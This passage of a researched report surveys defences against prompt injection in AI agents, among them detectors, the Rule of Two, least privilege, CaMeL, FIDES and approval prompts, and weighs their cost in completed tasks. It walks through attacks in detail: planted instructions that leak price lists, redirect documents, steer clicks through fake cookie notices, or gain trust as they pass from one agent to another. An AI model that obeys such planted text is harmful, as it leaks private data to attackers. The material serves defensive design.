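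The theorem also assumes that innocent messages are varied and that the filter accepts nearly all of them. It doesn't apply to a filter that accepts only a few expected messages, because a choice among so few can hide almost nothing. Rejecting only texts that look unusual would not be enough, since the attacker's message looks normal. Rewriting each message might destroy the hidden instruction, but Ball and colleagues show that this can also fail if the edits are mild enough for a watermark (a hidden statistical mark in text) to survive.

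### When the checked text isn't the text the model uses

Even a perfect detector protects the company only if the model reads the same text that the detector checked. The steel supplier could edit its price sheet after a scanner approves it but before the assistant opens it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) is the first study of flaws in language-model agents that arise when outside data changes after an agent checks it but before the agent acts on it. The study used 66 realistic tasks. Three countermeasures together, one of which monitored files and other outside data for changes, reduced the share of vulnerable runs from 12% to 8%. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes later work that found the same flaw in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change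 between an agent's plan and its action.

For a shared document, the company can ensure that the model reads exactly what was scanned by saving a copy, scanning it, and giving the model that same copy. The assistant may then miss a genuine price change made a minute ago, but this is usually a small loss. Links are harder to check because a harmless document can link to a page that its owner fills in after the scan, or that shows the scanner and the assistant different content. The company would have to scan every tool result just before it enters the context window.

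A check made before the model processes a text can miss some attacks. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes an attack on xAI's assistant in which the instructions became readable only during the model's processing. Ball and colleagues' proof also depends on the model doing work that the filter doesn't. The remedy is to check again after that work, so a company has to treat text that the assistant produces from an outsider's material as the outsider's text too. The argument therefore rules out relying on a single scan when a document arrives, but not inspection in general.

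### Why an incomplete check can still be useful

Security rarely depends on complete detection. Amer and colleagues point out that Cohen proved no algorithm can identify every computer virus, but companies still use antivirus software. Glukhov and colleagues themselves note that computer security often deals with "unsolvable" problems, and recommend managing the risk with measures such as access controls and monitoring.

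In the earlier example with 20 attacks among a million form submissions, suppose that each successful attack costs the company $100,000. If every attack that reached the assistant succeeded, the company would lose $2 million a year without a detector and $100,000 with one that stopped 95% of them. Amer and colleagues give a general formula in which the expected loss from each use is at least *ασλ*, where *α* is the chance that the user is an attacker, *σ* the chance that the attack gets through, and *λ* the least that a success would cost. A detector is worthwhile if it lowers *σ*, even if *σ* never reaches zero. But attackers who revise their texts will raise *σ* again, so the company can't assume that the detector will keep stopping 95% of attacks.

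Inspection can also expose an attacker whose first attempts fail, and David C advises companies to watch for failed tool calls as another early sign of an attack. He is wary of any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

A check can be complete if the format is as narrow as that of the delivery box. A field that accepts any date within one century has 36,525 possible values, and none of them is an instruction. Amer and colleagues count such formats among the rules that a filter can enforce exactly. An attacker can still enter a false date. Some short fields can't be checked completely, because a rule that admits all real company names would also admit a short sentence.

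Glukhov and colleagues extend the idea to whole messages. A developer writes a small set of templates, such as "[Sender] requests a meeting on [date] at [time]", and software reduces each email to the template that fits it best. Because there are few templates, the developer can test in advance how the next model or tool handles each one. Names and other free text are stored separately, where that model can't read them. This method discards anything unexpected in an email, which is a problem because an unusual enquiry may be the one that most needs an answer.

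But a company doesn't have to force every enquiry into a template. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper for programs can work without judging every program correctly, if it has a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. By analogy, the oven company could let its assistant handle requests for brochures and delivery dates in fixed formats, and leave the odd but harmless enquiries to its staff. If the assistant also reads the message box, the company can't check that text exactly. However, Amer and colleagues show that software can still block a specified set of actions without error if it inspects every action before it happens.

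## Designs that restrict what the model can do after reading

Even if some planted instructions always get past inspection, a company can design its software so that a model that obeys one does little damage. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The simplest way to do this is to remove a permission that the attack needs. More elaborate designs keep the permissions and use ordinary software to track where each piece of data came from. All of these designs make some legitimate tasks harder or impossible.

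### Splitting the assistant in two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's three conditions for theft into a rule for designers. Until models can reliably detect and refuse planted instructions, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session, unless a person supervises it:

- A: It can process untrustworthy input.
- B: It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
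- C: It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a database record, so the rule also covers attacks that corrupt records without stealing them.

The oven company's assistant has all three properties, and the company could replace it with two agents. One would read enquiries and answer strangers but have no access to the CRM (A and C). It could send brochures and delivery dates, but no enquiry could make it reveal prices it had never seen. The other would read enquiries and customer records and report to staff, but couldn't send or change anything (A and B).

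The agents would need separate sessions, because a shared context window would let the agent that writes to strangers read the price list. The internal agent's answers would also have to be displayed without external images, because the agent could use them to send data out.

Meta warns that agents that follow the rule can still fail, for instance when a user confirms a warning without reading it. It also expects that some useful jobs, such as unsupervised background processes, will not fit the rule.

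### Least privilege and fixed destinations

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its current task needs. A model answering an enquiry might need only the lead record that contains it. The software around the model would issue a credential for that record alone. A planted instruction might still cause the model to request the customer list, but the CRM would reject the request.

This protection doesn't depend on how well the model resists, but the company must know in advance what the task needs. The company should also check what the single record contains. If staff have noted the largest discount they would accept, the stranger could ask for that.

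OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised. In ShareLeak, for example, the agent had permission for every step, but nobody at the company had asked it to email records to a stranger.

The company can restrict recipients in the same way. Its software would copy the reply address from the form's email field, and the model would write only the body of the message. An instruction to send the results to another address would then have no effect. The stranger would still receive the reply, but if the model can also access only a single record, the reply can reveal only public material and whatever that record contains. For routine enquiries, these two settings would have prevented the theft of the price list without a detector or a second model. They suit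 an assistant with one narrow job but would severely limit one that employees use for all kinds of work.

Destination allowlists apply the same idea to web requests, although EchoLeak and the attack on Superhuman got data out through permitted sites. OpenAI instead checks whole addresses against an independent index of the public web, partly because strict site lists produce frequent warnings that can train people to click through them. OpenAI promises only that an agent won't quietly leak a user's data through the address itself. A page that passes the check may still contain a planted instruction.

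### Six patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model can offer reliable guarantees, so they describe six designs for more limited agents.

| Pattern | How it works | What a planted instruction could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Cause a wrong choice from the list, if it is in the request itself |
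| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading untrusted data | Change what a call contains, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and calls tools, and another without tools reads untrusted text | Change a value that the planner passes along unseen |
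| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program before any untrusted data arrives | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the request from the context once the model has acted on it | Influence the first action but not the final answer |

Map-reduce would suit the weekly summary at the oven company. Thirty-one separate model calls would each read one enquiry and return a category, such as "brochure request" or "complaint". Monday's message could cause its own call to return the wrong category, but it couldn't affect the other thirty. The representative would receive a table of categories, which is less useful than a written summary.

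### CaMeL: a plan made before reading

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an assistant's work between two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never receives untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools. The quarantined model's results go into named variables, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without reading their contents.

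This separation doesn't stop an attacker from changing the data that the plan uses. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes replaces Bob's address with their own. The privileged model still carries out its original plan, but the document goes to the attacker.

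Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues used this example in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (March 2025), which introduced a system called CaMeL. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, calls it the first defence he has seen that claims strong guarantees. It handles the request in five steps:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It sees none of the notes.
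2. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The program finds the notes, has the quarantined model extract an address and a document name, fetches the document and emails it.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It makes the tool calls and gives the notes to the quarantined model, which must answer in a set format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with the people who may read it. A value derived from others inherits their tags.
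5. Before each tool call, a policy (a short Python function) examines the tags and allows or denies the call.

The address came from notes that other people can edit, so the policy for sending email blocks the message or requires the employee to approve it. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes an extension of CaMeL, explains that planted text can change the value of a variable but can't pass instructions back to the planner.

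CaMeL therefore guarantees that untrusted text can't add a step to the plan, provided that the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. Protecting the data also depends on correct tags and policies. The poisoned skill in Copilot Cowork would violate the first condition, because a planner has to read a skill to follow it.

Planning before reading also limits what the assistant can do. In ForcedLeak, the employee asked the agent to answer a lead's questions. CaMeL's planner would have to write its program without seeing those questions. The program might search the product catalogue, but nothing in the employee's request would require it to search for other leads' email addresses, so the theft would probably have failed. But an honest customer would get no proper answer if their question needed a search that the program didn't include.

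### Labels for a form comment and a customer list

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, which labels data by source and secrecy and blocks actions that would combine the labels in forbidden ways. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system whose rules are simple enough to work through by hand.

FIDES gives each piece of data one label that marks it as trusted or untrusted and another that lists who may read it. When a model writes something based on several pieces, the result is untrusted if any piece is untrusted, and only people allowed to read every piece may read it.

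Suppose a stranger types a comment into the oven company's form. The comment is untrusted, and both the staff and the stranger may read it. The customer list is trusted, and only the staff may read it. Anything the model writes using both is untrusted, and its permitted readers are {staff, stranger} ∩ {staff} = {staff}.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, use two policies for tools that send data out. The software allows a call if the model decided on it from trusted data alone, or if every recipient may read what the call sends. For the form comment, they produce these decisions:

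| Proposed action | Check | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Email the customer list to an address in the comment | The comment prompted the call, and the recipient isn't on the staff | Block |
| Show an employee a summary of the comment and the matching customers | The employee is on the staff | Allow |
| Send the stranger a reply based on the comment and a public brochure | The comment prompted the call, but the stranger may read both sources | Allow |

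The software assigns the labels without checking whether the comment sounds malicious, so an attacker can't change them by rewording it.

The rules can also block legitimate replies. If the customer list is in the context window when the model writes the brochure reply, the reply inherits the list's label and the software blocks it. If two enquiries are in the same window, the assistant can reply to neither person, because {staff, stranger 1} ∩ {staff, stranger 2} = {staff}. This prevents one stranger from reading another's enquiry, but the company must handle each enquiry in a separate context.

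FIDES reduces the problem by hiding data from the planner. When a tool returns data whose label would restrict the context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can then have a quarantined model answer a narrow question about the contents. A yes or no carries one bit, and a choice among five kinds of enquiry carries about 2.3 bits, which is too little to convey an instruction. A company can therefore let such answers guide the planner's next step. The planner can also open a variable and read all of it, but the policies then restrict what it may do.

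### Harm that the rules permit

A false summary passes every check because showing it to an employee is allowed. Costa and colleagues point out that an email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary. A stranger's email could also make the model report that the company had already promised a 40% discount. Telling the employee that the summary draws on an outsider's text would help them judge it, but someone would still have to verify the facts.

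Data can also leak through the assistant's choice between permitted actions. Suppose it sends one public brochure to people whose employer is already a customer and another to everyone else. A stranger who gives a competitor as their employer learns from the brochure whether that competitor buys from the company. FIDES tracks data that a model copies or transforms, but not what an outsider can infer from the model's choice of action. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would essentially require forbidding any publicly visible action after the agent has read something secret. Each enquiry reveals only one bit, but a stranger could test a thousand names.

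CaMeL can track some of these choices. For example, it would refuse to send an email from a part of the program that runs only when a secret condition holds. But Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that CaMeL updates a variable's tag only when an assignment to that variable runs. If a secret makes the program skip the assignment, the variable's value reveals the secret while its tag still marks it as public. CaMeL also retries failed programs, which can leak one bit per attempt. The first flaw would be hard to exploit because the planner writes the program without reading the attacker's text. Garby and colleagues built an alternative with computer-checked security proofs, and an agent based on it resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs.

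The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents and describes an attack it calls branch steering. A plan for browsing the web normally includes closing any cookie notice. The researchers put a fake notice inside an advertisement, the model that reads the screen identified it as genuine, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site without departing from its plan. Clicks are harder for a policy to restrict than a tool called "send email", because a click could do almost anything, depending on what is under the pointer.

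*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes a defence that sets in advance which web requests each branch of the plan may make. It blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks from four published benchmarks.

#### When one agent instructs another

Companies increasingly have one agent delegate work to others, which can undo CaMeL's protection. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents: a coordinator, one that read a database and one that sent messages. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to go to Julie on Slack. The researchers had planted in the database an instruction to email the applicants' data to an outside address.

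The first two agents correctly treated the planted text as data. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as its user's words. The messaging agent's planner read the planted instruction and added the email. Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules, but the planted text became trusted when it passed from the coordinator to the messaging agent.

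To fix this, Peters-Gill and colleagues made agents pass instructions and data separately, with software that rejects any instruction derived from a tool's output. They tested five models on 949 attacks each. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% succeeded when each agent ran CaMeL by itself, and none succeeded with the fix.

### The cost in completed tasks

Most measurements of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases (*AgentDojo*, 2024). The tasks take place in simulated versions of an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and Slack (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026). The planted text appears where outsiders could write it, such as in the body of an email. A program then checks what changed, for instance whether the agent sent an email, so the results don't depend on a model's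 judgement.

In tests by Costa and colleagues, 152 attacks succeeded against GPT-4o with no protection. FIDES stopped them all when it enforced its policies. With the policies off, 21 succeeded even though FIDES hid untrusted text in variables, because the planner could choose to open a variable and follow the instructions inside.

The perfect score is partly due to how the researchers assigned labels. They marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. A company has to label its fields before it knows where attackers will write, and a single field wrongly marked as trusted would let an attack through.

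| Design and test | Model | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES with policies, AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 82% | 52% |
| CaMeL without policies, MultiAgentDojo | GPT-4.1 | 78% | 38% |
| CaMeL without policies, MultiAgentDojo | GPT-5.5 | 87% | 73% |
| CaMeL without policies, AssetOpsBench | GPT-5.5 | 88% | 82% |
| CaMeL without policies, AssetOpsBench | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 67% |

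(The FIDES figures average the four settings, weighted by their number of tasks. The CaMeL figures come from Peters-Gill and colleagues. MultiAgentDojo divides AgentDojo's tools among several agents, and AssetOpsBench covers the management of industrial equipment.)

Stronger models generally lose less performance, but Claude Fable 5 still lost 21 percentage points on AssetOpsBench. The main reason for failure was that the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. The fix for multiple agents reduced performance further, lowering GPT-5.5's score from 73% to 66% on MultiAgentDojo.

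Reports of CaMeL's score on the original AgentDojo differ widely. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give 67%, though their reference for the figure points to a different paper. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that, in a run of an adapted version, none of the 629 attacks succeeded but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks (30%). Differences in models and set-up could explain much of the gap. CaMeL's program has to process tool output that the planner has never seen, so it needs an exact description of the output's format. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions to get reasonable results.

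Garby and colleagues report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed. The CaMeL rows in the table therefore probably understate how much full protection reduces task completion. The checks would stop the document from going to the false address in Bob's meeting notes, so a company worried about data theft can't leave them off.

CaMeL also requires more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.8 times the input tokens and 2.7 times the output tokens on the median task with GPT-4o. For agents that operate a computer, the version by Foerster and colleagues kept at most 57% of the leading models' performance. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with five for AgentDojo tasks, because the planner had to prepare for many screens that might never appear.

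Some successors try to recover the lost tasks by letting the agent react to what it reads. *SecureClaw* reports that its own system, which doesn't plan everything in advance, completed 59 tasks in the comparison in which CaMeL completed 29. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a system that uses a single agent and checks the code it writes. The system completed about as many tasks as CaMeL and blocked every attack but one, in which the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review that recommended another.

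The GPT-5.5 results make it unclear whether CaMeL's guarantee justifies the loss in performance. Without CaMeL, the model resisted all 949 attacks on MultiAgentDojo, so adding CaMeL prevented no additional attacks on that test, and it lowered the model's score by 13 points. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the result doesn't show resistance to adaptive ones. CaMeL's advantage is against attacks that nobody has written yet, which matters most to a company that can't tolerate even one leak. A company that mainly wants fewer incidents may do better with a strong model and narrow permissions.

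### Asking a person

When a policy blocks an action, the agent can ask a person to approve it. Kolluri and colleagues argue that this changes how to judge the drawbacks of these designs. Earlier studies compared a protected agent that never asks for help with an unprotected one that acts without restriction. Many products already ask before any consequential action, so a fairer comparison would count how often each agent has to ask.

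Prudentia's developers ran AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini and counted the approvals each agent needed for the tasks it completed. An ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action needed 48, FIDES needed 19, and Prudentia needed about 17. Without any approvals, the ordinary agent could complete 24% of the tasks, FIDES 50% and Prudentia 59%.

Prudentia does better partly because its planner has access to the policies and can avoid breaking them. It can also prompt the user to endorse a whole document instead of approving each action. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But if the email also contains a planted instruction, the endorsement marks that as trusted too, so carelessly endorsing a document can do more damage than carelessly approving a single action.

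There is little evidence on how often people approve actions without checking them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and Debenedetti and colleagues name user fatigue as a limitation of CaMeL. Kolluri and colleagues cite studies from 2011 and 2016 for the claim that frequent security prompts lead people to approve without looking. But in their own experiments they assume that a person would stop every attack, and they don't test how often someone approves a planted action. Willison mentions that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged, which suggests that expertise isn't enough, though this is only one case.

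The content of the confirmation prompt probably matters as much as the number of prompts. A representative who sees only "Send this reply?" has to find the problem herself. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing the labels and the origin of the data, which attackers can't alter. For the oven company, the prompt could warn that the reply contains other customers' prices and that the request came from the public form. Software should generate this warning from the labels, because a model that has read the enquiry might describe the reply as routine.

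### What the large vendors have deployed

By late 2026, the large vendors relied mostly on approvals and on limits for particular channels through which data can leave. OpenAI uses an address check called Safe Url in ChatGPT, its Atlas browser and Deep Research. Small applications that ChatGPT builds run in a sandbox that requires consent before any unexpected communication.

Salesforce combines Trusted URLs with default approvals, and Microsoft's Copilot Cowork also requires approval before sending most messages. According to Kolluri and colleagues, GitHub Copilot Chat, Microsoft's programming assistant, can make read-only tool calls without approval but needs it for others. This rule is safe only if fetching a web page also needs approval, because the address can carry data out.

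Full information-flow control requires more work from the customer, who has to label the company's data, write a policy for each tool, and update both whenever a form or connector changes. Debenedetti and colleagues list this work among CaMeL's limitations. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies, and hopes for a version with good default settings. A vendor could set some of these defaults because it knows which fields a public form fills in, but only the oven company knows which of its price lists are secret.
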